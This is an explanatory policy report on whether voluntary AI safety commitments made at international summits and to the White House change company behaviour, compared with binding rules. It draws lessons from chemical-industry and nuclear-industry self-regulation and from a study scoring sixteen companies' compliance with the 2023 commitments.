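# Voluntary AI safety commitments, binding rules, and civil society at international AI summits

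## Voluntary commitments, binding rules and AI summits: the terms and the question

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that the law does not require a company to make and that carries no legal penalty of its own. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made a series of safety pledges, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft and publish what they find. Governments asked for many of these pledges, and companies announced several of them at international summits.

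A binding rule is a duty set by law or treaty that an authority can enforce. Politicians sometimes describe voluntary pledges as binding. When six companies signed a one-page safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). The accord is a pledge because it states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026).

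Most of the pledges concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A company usually sets out the details in a safety framework, a published document that lists the severe risks it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and the actions it takes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are two examples. Civil society means organised groups outside government and industry, such as rights groups, trade unions, consumer bodies and independent research institutes. These groups cannot force a company to do anything, and people disagree about how much they contribute at the summits.

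There have been four summits so far. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023, where governments agreed in the Bletchley Declaration to cooperate on AI risks. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. France hosted the third in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, and it ended with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026, and it produced a declaration and some further company pledges. Geneva is due to host the next in 2027.

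Did any of this change what companies do, and can it replace law? Answering that requires explaining how a promise could work if there is no penalty for breaking it.

### How a pledge can change behaviour without a law

Reputation is one reason a company might keep a voluntary commitment. The company states publicly what it will do, outsiders compare its conduct with its words, and it loses goodwill if the two don't match. If managers foresee that loss, they keep the promise. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit, adds that every step depends on somebody watching.

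The best evidence on this comes from environmental policy, where governments have run voluntary programmes since the 1980s. Coglianese and Nash (2016) reviewed the research in *Motivating Without Mandates* and found that firms that join tend to spend more on advertising and value customer goodwill more. That fits the reputational explanation, though it mostly shows why firms sign. Malhotra (2019), a political economist at Stanford, notes evidence that consumers watch prices and don't care much about how ethically companies behave.

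Staff may have more influence than customers over AI companies, because skilled researchers are scarce. Google's employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a military contract, and the company then promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Customers and activists can boycott a company, which is a less precise way to apply pressure. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study, models how firms restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott when no regulator is active.

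A pledge can also help rivals coordinate. Several developers might each be willing to test more slowly and carefully, but only if the others did too. By making a joint promise, they learn what the others intend and have an occasion to share information about risks.

Another motive for voluntary commitments is to head off regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this with polluting firms. The firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Seeing this, consumers decide whether organising for a stricter law is worth the expense. If it is, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. The firms therefore have a reason to clean up just enough to keep consumers from organising, and they clean up more when the threat of a law is more credible.

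The data fit the prediction. American releases of seventeen toxic chemicals that were then unregulated fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992, and states with proportionally more members of conservation groups had lower releases. Membership is only a stand-in for the threat of regulation. Although the cuts were voluntary, a binding federal law had required firms to disclose their releases since the start of the period, and Maxwell and colleagues suspect that this disclosure raised the threat of regulation in most states.

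Finally, companies can try out practices that legislators later turn into duties, which is called codification. Wildeford gives the example of aviation, where airlines adopted technical standards through their own associations before federal regulators built on them. A pledge is easier to correct than a law, which may require the wrong thing for years if it is written too early. A pledge can also apply across countries with different legal systems. It can acquire legal weight without a new statute, because courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what comparable companies do. A safety practice that most of the industry has promised and follows may therefore become part of what counts as reasonable care.

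### How pledges fail

Many pledges are too vague to break. The White House commitments of 2023 included "protecting children" and "advancing privacy" without saying what would count as either. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the text into 30 yes-or-no tests and had two researchers apply them separately to 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, about 76 per cent, and ambiguous wording was a main source of the disagreements. If people who spend months on the text read it differently, a company can almost certainly find a reading that suits it.

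Precisely worded commitments are of little use if nobody verifies compliance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes AI developers as defining what safety means, judging whether they have met their own standard and interpreting the results. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that technical proofs of good conduct mean something only if a trusted third party backs them, and that pure self-regulation has no such party. An example from environmental policy is the US Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas register, which had little monitoring. According to research that Coglianese and Nash cite, participants reported selectively, claiming reductions while their emissions rose.

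Competition is a harder problem because it may lead even a sincere company to break its commitments. Wildeford calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody cheated. A developer that skips safety tests ships sooner and spends less. Signing a pledge doesn't change that incentive unless the other developers can see a breach and penalize it.

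Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, worked through an example with two countries that each levy a tariff of 100 per cent. They can agree to cut tariffs, and if one cheats, the other can suspend the deal for a time. A cut of 5 per cent holds if the threatened suspension lasts two periods. But as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, and even the threat of permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The example concerns states, and the exact figures depend on its assumptions, but the logic also applies to companies. The more a company gives up by keeping a promise, the more punishment it takes to make the company keep it. Breaking a pledge brings very little punishment, so one should expect the pledges that survive to be those that require little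 sacrifice.

Some companies never sign voluntary commitments. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) flagship programme, Performance Track, had about 575 members at its peak in 2008, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. Researchers describe a "participation paradox" in which the programmes with the best rewards set demanding entry conditions that few firms bother to meet. Because frontier AI has far fewer developers, wide coverage is easier to reach, but one capable company outside the pledge can also undo much of its value.

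Companies that sign voluntary commitments can also withdraw from them. Google dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance in early 2025, citing competition and a more complicated geopolitical landscape. Wildeford acknowledges that the change may have been justified. If it was, the freedom to withdraw worked as its defenders say it should. The problem is that the company alone decides whether its reasons are good enough.

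### Replacing rules, filling the gap, or working alongside them

People who defend voluntary commitments often defend different things, and the evidence that would support one position may do nothing for another.

The boldest position is that pledges can replace rules. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the September 2026 accord as a path toward a self-regulation standard for frontier AI, but granted that it left questions open. American policy currently leans the same way. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would stick to a self-regulatory framework for major developers. Self-regulation can work only if companies keep burdensome promises even when no law is expected. The record of voluntary environmental programmes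 has not been encouraging. Coglianese and Nash conclude that such programmes are at best a modest supplement to regulation, and the OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* found their environmental effectiveness "often questionable".

A more cautious position is that pledges fill the gap until rules arrive. Under the White House commitments of 2023, for example, companies said they intended to keep their pledges until regulations on the same issues came into force. This approach depends on the rules arriving, and pledges may delay them.

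Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with voters, activists and government officials. They asked how strongly people supported strict environmental laws, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described voluntary efforts by industry and asked again. The efforts varied in depth (containers with 30 or 70 per cent recycled content) and in breadth (half the companies or all of them). In simulations, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 per cent of cases when industry did nothing. The figure fell to 16 per cent when every company made a shallow promise, and to 4 per cent when every company made a deep one. Most of the drop therefore came from having every company take part, rather than from the depth of the promise. A summit pledge with many signatories and modest terms is similarly broad and shallow.

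*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports contrary evidence from two studies, in which announcements of new corporate practices, such as a switch to cage-free eggs, could increase support for laws requiring them, with effects that depended on people's politics. Perhaps people took the announcements as a sign that the problem was real. None of these experiments concerned AI, and the effect may not run in the same direction there. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, voluntary action that delays a law can still leave both firms and consumers better off, because it spares them the expense of lobbying over it.

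The remaining position is that pledges work only alongside rules, or at least with a regulatory backstop, a public authority able to step in with legal force when self-regulation fails. Coglianese and Nash hold this view. Their leading example is the EPA's 33/50 programme of the 1990s, which asked firms to cut releases of seventeen chemicals by 33 per cent and then by 50. Before the programme began, the EPA had announced plans to regulate most of those chemicals.

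If the threat of a law makes companies keep their promises, and widely signed promises make people less inclined to demand a law, then a popular pledge can weaken the pressure on companies to keep it.

### Five questions to put to a pledge

General arguments go only so far, since a vague promise that nobody checks and a precise one with outside audits are both "voluntary". The same five questions can be put to each:

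1. What exactly did the companies promise? A duty to test a model for named risks before release is something one can check, and a duty to "advance" safety is not.
2. Who checks? It may be the company itself, a government, a civil society group working from public documents, or an external auditor, meaning an outside body that examines whether the safety controls work as claimed.
3. What follows a breach? Possible answers include bad press, expulsion from a group, a lost contract and nothing.
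4. Who stays outside? This covers developers that did not sign and also people whom the technology affects but who had no say in the terms.
5. Did practice change, compared with what would have happened anyway?

Documents and news reports can usually settle the first four. The last is much harder, and commentators often instead answer the easier question of whether companies kept their word.

### Why keeping a promise proves so little

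Three invented companies, Larch, Alder and Hazel, each release four models a year. Larch and Alder sign a pledge to red-team every model, which means testing it by trying to make it fail or behave harmfully. Hazel does not sign.

| Company | Signed? | Models tested in the year before | Models tested in the year after | Kept the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | Yes | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Yes |
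| Alder | Yes | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | No |
| Hazel | No | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Made none |

Larch gets full marks on any scorecard, but the pledge didn't change its testing. It was already testing everything because its largest customer, a hospital chain, insisted on it. Alder broke its promise, yet it tested two more models than before. Some of that increase might have happened without the pledge, since Hazel added a test without signing anything, perhaps because testing tools had become cheaper. If Alder would also have added one test without the pledge, then the pledge accounts for (3 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 1 extra test, and Alder is the only company it affected, even though Alder failed to keep it.

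Even that estimate is uncertain. Alder may have signed because a new head of safety was already planning more tests, so the estimate may count the effect of that appointment as an effect of the pledge. It could also understate the pledge's effect if Hazel tested more because its rivals' promise embarrassed it.

Real programmes have had the same problem. Coglianese and Nash recount that one study of 33/50 credited it with cutting toxic releases by about 28 per cent in three years. Another found that firms had made most of the reductions before the programme began, which suggests that they joined to get credit for work already done. A third found that the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared when the data excluded two ozone-depleting substances, which firms had to phase out anyway under the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty. For Performance Track, the EPA never collected data on trends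 among non-members, so it could not show that the programme had caused any improvement. In The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Coglianese and Nash write that when they compared members with similar non-members, the members were keener on community outreach but no more responsible.

Downs and colleagues illustrate the point with school orchestras. A board member finds that an orchestra with far fewer rehearsals makes no more mistakes than a well-funded one, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that the less-rehearsed orchestra may have switched to easier music. States likewise tend to write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so their compliance looks excellent. The important measure is an agreement's "depth", meaning how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done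 without it.

The comparison is even harder for frontier AI. There are few developers, most of the leading ones sign, and much of what they do is secret, so it is difficult to find a comparable company that didn't sign. The remaining evidence is circumstantial: whether a practice began before or after the promise, whether it stopped when the promise lapsed, whether companies outside the pledge also adopted it, and whether a signatory did something expensive that it had earlier declined to do. Wang and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, a public report about six months after signing in which each company describes what it did for each commitment and what it would not have done otherwise. The report would still rely on each company's own account of what it would have done without the commitment, but that account would be on record.

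## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

In the American chemical industry, researchers can compare companies that signed a safety pledge with similar ones that did not, which is hard to do for frontier AI. About a third of the industry's plants belonged to companies in a voluntary safety programme, and federal law required plants inside and outside the programme to report their toxic emissions. American nuclear operators run a much stricter scheme with a far better reputation, but its effect is harder to measure because every operator joined.

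### What chemical companies promised

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and polls showed that people who lived far from a plant didn't distinguish one company from another. The industry also expected stricter regulation.

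The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, which began in Canada in 1985. The American trade association adopted it at the end of the decade and made it a condition of membership for roughly 180 companies, which produced most of the industry's output. Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes let each company set its own targets. The pollution code, for example, asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

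Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one, and antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other.

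Civil society also checked whether members were keeping their promise to make their safety policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

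### What happened to pollution and accidents

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because some are far more poisonous than others. Big plants also emit more than small ones, so King and Lenox estimated what a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit each year. They scored each plant by the gap between its actual and expected emissions.

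The companies that joined were larger, better known and more polluting relative to their branch of the industry than those that stayed out. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a test that relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were fairly confident that the programme had not helped, but much less sure that it had done harm.

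The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same years, so members' totals alone could have made Responsible Care look like a success. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. If so, comparing the two groups understates the programme's benefits.

Comparing members with non-members can also mislead because companies choose whether to join. A company that finds pollution hard to cut might sign up to get help, and would then compare badly with non-members whatever the programme did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant under study. Their working paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New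 Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company. When Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing there has changed. Such cases let researchers separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining, provided cleaner methods don't spread from one plant to the other.

Among 3,278 plants studied between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent relative to comparable non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of reductions. I would not rely on the exact figure.

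The working paper covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee. It, too, found no average reduction, but it found increases of only 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some versions of the analysis. Any increase may have happened because membership reassured neighbours and regulators, which reduced the pressure on companies to clean up.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. A second method gave a reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants a year, so the size is again uncertain. Li and colleagues found no significant benefit between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because non-members had caught up. They also suggest that safety measures are in every plant's own interest. An explosion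 damages the company's property, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the emissions. By that logic, AI companies should be more willing to protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), which are a valuable asset, than to keep promises that mainly protect strangers.

### What certification added

When reporters asked about the pollution findings, the industry replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of the original activities in Responsible Care, the industry's pledge, in 1988 and 75 per cent in 2002, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

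The association made outside certification mandatory from 2005, as critics had asked. Accredited auditors visited headquarters and plants, every member had to complete the process by the end of 2007, and certificates needed renewal every three years. The published version of the study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), compared members with non-members across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li and colleagues found no such effect on accidents in a sample of 1,460 plants.

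The most likely explanation is that the auditors confirmed that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. A company with modest goals could pass if its paperwork was in order. Such audits can be useful, though. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Those plants had chosen certification, whereas Responsible Care imposed it on all its members.

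### How the nuclear industry polices itself

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, but also wanted the federal regulator to prescribe strict standards. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Nuclear operators had a strong reason to cooperate. Electricity can come from other sources, so one more accident might have closed every nuclear plant in the country. Walter McCarthy, who ran Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe how the industry changed.

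The fullest short account of INPO's methods is *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the report of the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Then, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were staff of other utilities who joined for a single inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and a week or two on the report. INPO matched industry salaries, which government agencies often cannot do, and its 2010 budget was $99 million.

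Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot, and a site that got a 5 had to shut down. One executive told Rees that seeing the rankings "hits you right between the eyeballs" (quoted in Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*).

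Outsiders never see these grades. INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry, but Rees noticed that they were strangely tactful because chief executives worried about who might read them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its former head James Ellis credits this with making discussions more candid. The public therefore has to take the inspections on trust. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has accused INPO of not being rigorous enough at some plants and asked whether an organisation funded by the industry can be impartial.

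Utilities also have a financial reason to earn good INPO ratings. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is allowed to see the ratings and charges lower premiums to the sites with the best ones. No utility has ever left INPO, and one that did would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and would probably lose its cover.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, backs up INPO's self-regulation. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. The best-known test of this arrangement was at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where from December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. More inspections, meetings and stern letters changed little. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut, an INPO panel condemned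 the company's plan for restarting it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Taylor and Wolak present the episode as proof of INPO's power over its members, but it shows at least as clearly that years of peer pressure had failed before the regulator acted.

### How much credit INPO deserves

The nuclear industry's record improved substantially after Three Mile Island. By 2010 automatic emergency shutdowns had become much rarer, and the collective radiation accident rate was a sixth of its 1980s level. Reactors produced about 91 per cent of their maximum possible output, up from less than 50 per cent in the early 1970s.

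Taylor and Wolak think INPO was a major cause, but they list several others. The NRC changed its own oversight after the accident. Ownership became concentrated in fewer, more experienced utilities, until ten held over 70 per cent of capacity. State regulators and new electricity markets began to reward plants that ran more reliably. Every utility belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The evidence that INPO succeeded is therefore of a weaker kind than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution, even though the story of INPO's success is more convincing.

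### What the nuclear scheme had that the chemical one lacked

| Question | Responsible Care before certification | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| What did members promise? | To adopt management practices, with targets of their own choosing | To accept inspection against industry-wide standards |
| Who checked? | The company itself | Inspectors from INPO and other utilities |
| What followed a failure? | Pressure from peers, and a threat of expulsion that the association never carried out | A bad grade in front of peers, higher premiums, and possible closure by the NRC |
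| Who stayed outside? | Most chemical companies, though members made most of the output | No operator |
| Did practice change? | No measured gain on pollution, fewer accidents in the early years | Large gains, with no comparison group |

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. Responsible Care later added outside certification without penalties tied to pollution levels, and this did not reduce emissions. That fits their view, although INPO's features were introduced together and nobody can say how well its inspections would have worked without the NRC. The outsiders need not be officials. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes discipline members through either the threat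 of regulation or pressure from non-governmental organisations.

The Deepwater Horizon commission gave two examples of what can happen when the regulator steps back. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market. Electricity companies also persuaded the government to rely on their own plan for storing toxic coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The commission picked these cases to support its argument for government oversight, so they don't show how common such failures are.

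### Where the comparison with AI is weak

AI companies are already borrowing parts of this model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory organisation based on the one that oversees American brokers. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the White House accord of September 2026 includes external auditors and board committees to review their findings. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

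Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI developers share the kind of danger that united the utilities, since an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island would damage every developer's reputation. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes that governments require leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer of their own, which Trout doesn't expect them to set up unprompted. Ellis was more doubtful that any industry could copy INPO, and asked in a 2015 talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, why it succeeds and why others can't reproduce it.

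Self-regulation is easier with few firms, but competition reduces that advantage. Like AI developers, the nuclear utilities were few, but government regulation limited competition between them, so a utility lost little by lending an engineer to inspect another's plant. An engineer from one AI developer who inspected another would see valuable secrets, and a bad grade could help a rival win customers. When the Deepwater Horizon commission proposed a body like INPO for offshore drilling, it cautioned that concerns about trade secrets and antitrust claims could be obstacles. Competition also makes caution more expensive. Taylor and Wolak warn that a reactor costing about $15 per megawatt-hour to run can sometimes sell its power for $3,000, which tempts the owner to postpone a safety shutdown. AI developers face a similar temptation whenever a rival is about to release a model.

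AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. INPO inspects fixed sites with a small number of known designs, so a grade is still informative two years later. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in that period, and inspectors can learn little about the new model's abilities from inspecting the old one.

Nuclear inspectors can count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses, and a well-run reactor usually earns more because it spends less time out of service. AI has no agreed safety measures of this kind, so insurers can't price the risk with much confidence and chief executives can dispute any ranking. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a law made companies report their emissions in a standard form. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals to adapt nuclear incident reporting to AI accidents and near-misses,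 which would begin to build a standard record for AI.

Competition between countries may be the hardest difference to overcome. When the NRC closed Peach Bottom, no foreign utility could take over Philadelphia Electric's customers. If an American regulator or insurer stopped an AI developer from releasing a model, users could switch to a foreign model that neither the regulator nor the insurer had any power over, and the American company would have a strong argument for leniency.

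## The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made eight safety promises to President Joe Biden's administration: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI never publicly signed. The official text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, is three pages long. In short, the companies promised to:

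1. Red-team their models, using their own staff and outside experts, for risks such as weapons development, hacking, self-replication and bias.
2. Work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from theft, including theft by insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, for example through a "bug bounty" that pays for each report.
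5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, through watermarks or records of where a file came from.
6. Publish reports on what each major new model can do, where it falls short and how the company tested it.
7. Research the risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support public education about AI.

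Some of these promises are much more demanding than others. The third includes a "robust insider threat detection program", which takes money and staff. The eighth describes work that most AI companies would gladly advertise anyway. The only firm undertaking in the second is to set up or join a forum where companies can develop shared standards.

### Which models the promises cover, and for how long

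The version that the first seven companies signed applied its promises about particular models only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and other leading models of the time as examples of that frontier. A company slightly behind its rivals could therefore release its best model yet without having to keep any of those promises for it.

In September the White House changed the comparison so that the promises about models apply to those "more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". This brought in companies behind the frontier, but it still leaves out cheaper models and new models about as capable as the last, however many people use them. The companies also didn't agree on how to measure a model's power, so each can decide for itself whether a new model is more powerful.

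The companies also intend the commitments to last only "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Nobody specified whether a state or foreign law would count, how much a law would have to cover, or who would decide that the commitments had ended.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

The study by Wang and colleagues is the fullest check on the commitments. They took the wording of their 30 tests from the commitments and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, research papers, usage policies and safety frameworks. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. If a test concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship.

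A company passed a test if its documents showed that it had done what the test asked. Otherwise it scored zero, whether the documents were inadequate or didn't exist. The overall score is the percentage of the 30 tests passed. OpenAI came top, and its score breaks down as follows:

| Commitment | Tests | OpenAI passed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | |
| Information sharing | 4 | 4 | |
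| Model weight security | 3 | 2 | Insider threat detection |
| Outside reporting of weaknesses | 2 | 2 | |
| Watermarks and records of origin | 4 | 4 | |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | Limitations; appropriate uses |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 3 | Empowering trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | Helping citizens understand AI |
| Total | 30 | 25 | |

OpenAI passed 25 of 30 tests (83.3 per cent). Every test counts equally, so commitments with more tests have more influence on the score. Public reporting makes up 23 per cent of the total and the security of model weights only 10 per cent, although a stolen model could do far more damage than an incomplete report. The weighting hardly affects OpenAI, which would score about 85 per cent if all eight commitments counted equally, but Meta scored 66.7 per cent overall despite getting zero for protecting its model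 weights.

### What the scores were

The average score was probably 53.3 per cent, since that figure matches the averages that Wang and colleagues give for the three groups of signatories. The published text has 53.3 per cent in the results but 54 per cent in the abstract, and different versions of the paper put the average at 52, 53 or 54 per cent. Anthropic (80.0 per cent), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3) followed OpenAI. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, or four tests out of 30, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

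Model weight security had the lowest average score, at 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Here too the published paper is inconsistent, with 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. The higher figure can't be right, because only five companies scored above zero and none passed more than two of the three tests. That makes at most 10 passes out of 48, or 20.8 per cent.

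Bug bounties and similar schemes also scored poorly, averaging 34.4 per cent, with eight companies at zero. These low scores are harder to excuse, because a company that wants outsiders to report problems has good reason to publicise the reward.

The companies scored highest on watermarks and records of origin, with an average of 92.2 per cent. Half of them raised that average by passing automatically, because they didn't make models that produce audio or images. The eight that did averaged 83.9 per cent, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

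Companies also scored high on other tests that required little of them. All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the test of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. All 16 also reported what their models could do, which helps them market the models. None passed the test of helping citizens understand the technology.

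### What a score leaves out

A company that scored zero may have done the work without publicising it. In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked companies what they had done about their AI pledges. It later published their emails, the first of which Schrantz (2025) sent on behalf of Amazon. Inflection replied that it encrypted its model weights and let only authorised staff handle them, after extra background checks. If so, it was doing much of what the third commitment covers, yet Wang and colleagues gave it zero there. Inflection also said it had no formal watermarking system, but it had received full marks for watermarking, apparently because it made no audio or image models. Its email shows how far a company's score can be from its own account of its work, but the email came after the cut-off and nobody has verified it, so it doesn't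 prove that the zero was wrong.

Some companies scored zero on a promise that barely applied to them. Palantir mostly builds software around other companies' models, so it had few unreleased weights to protect. It told the Brennan Center that most of the commitments were meant for firms that develop their own models. Wang and colleagues accept the general point and recommend that future pledges set different duties for different kinds of company.

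A pass can also mislead, because a company may publish something that sounds better than it is. Meta passed the test on protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which hides child sexual exploitation from detection. Wang and colleagues knew this but gave Meta the point because their rule was to credit any constructive step.

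OpenAI passed both tests on bug bounties. But a year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman objected in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models. Either OpenAI had changed the programme by December, or the two assessments applied different standards. OpenAI also passed all three tests on red-teaming. But according to a whistleblower, that same year it rushed GPT-4o's internal safety testing through in a week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. The published documents can show that a company tested a model, but they reveal much less about how good the testing was.

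### Whether the commitments changed anything

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the pledge had changed what a company did, because Wang and colleagues did not give companies a separate score for the period before they signed, or score any that didn't sign, such as xAI. Their automated searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so work from the six months before the first signing could also count.

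Some of the work companies cited began years before they signed the commitments. In its reply to the Brennan Center, Palantir cited a bug bounty it had started in 2019, four years before it signed. Under the eighth commitment, Google listed a map of part of the human brain that had taken more than ten years of research.

The scores also suggest that companies differed before they signed. The seven original signatories averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6 per cent. The first group had two more months to publish, but both groups had over 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues think the gap more likely arose because the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. The White House may have started with the companies that had the most to disclose.

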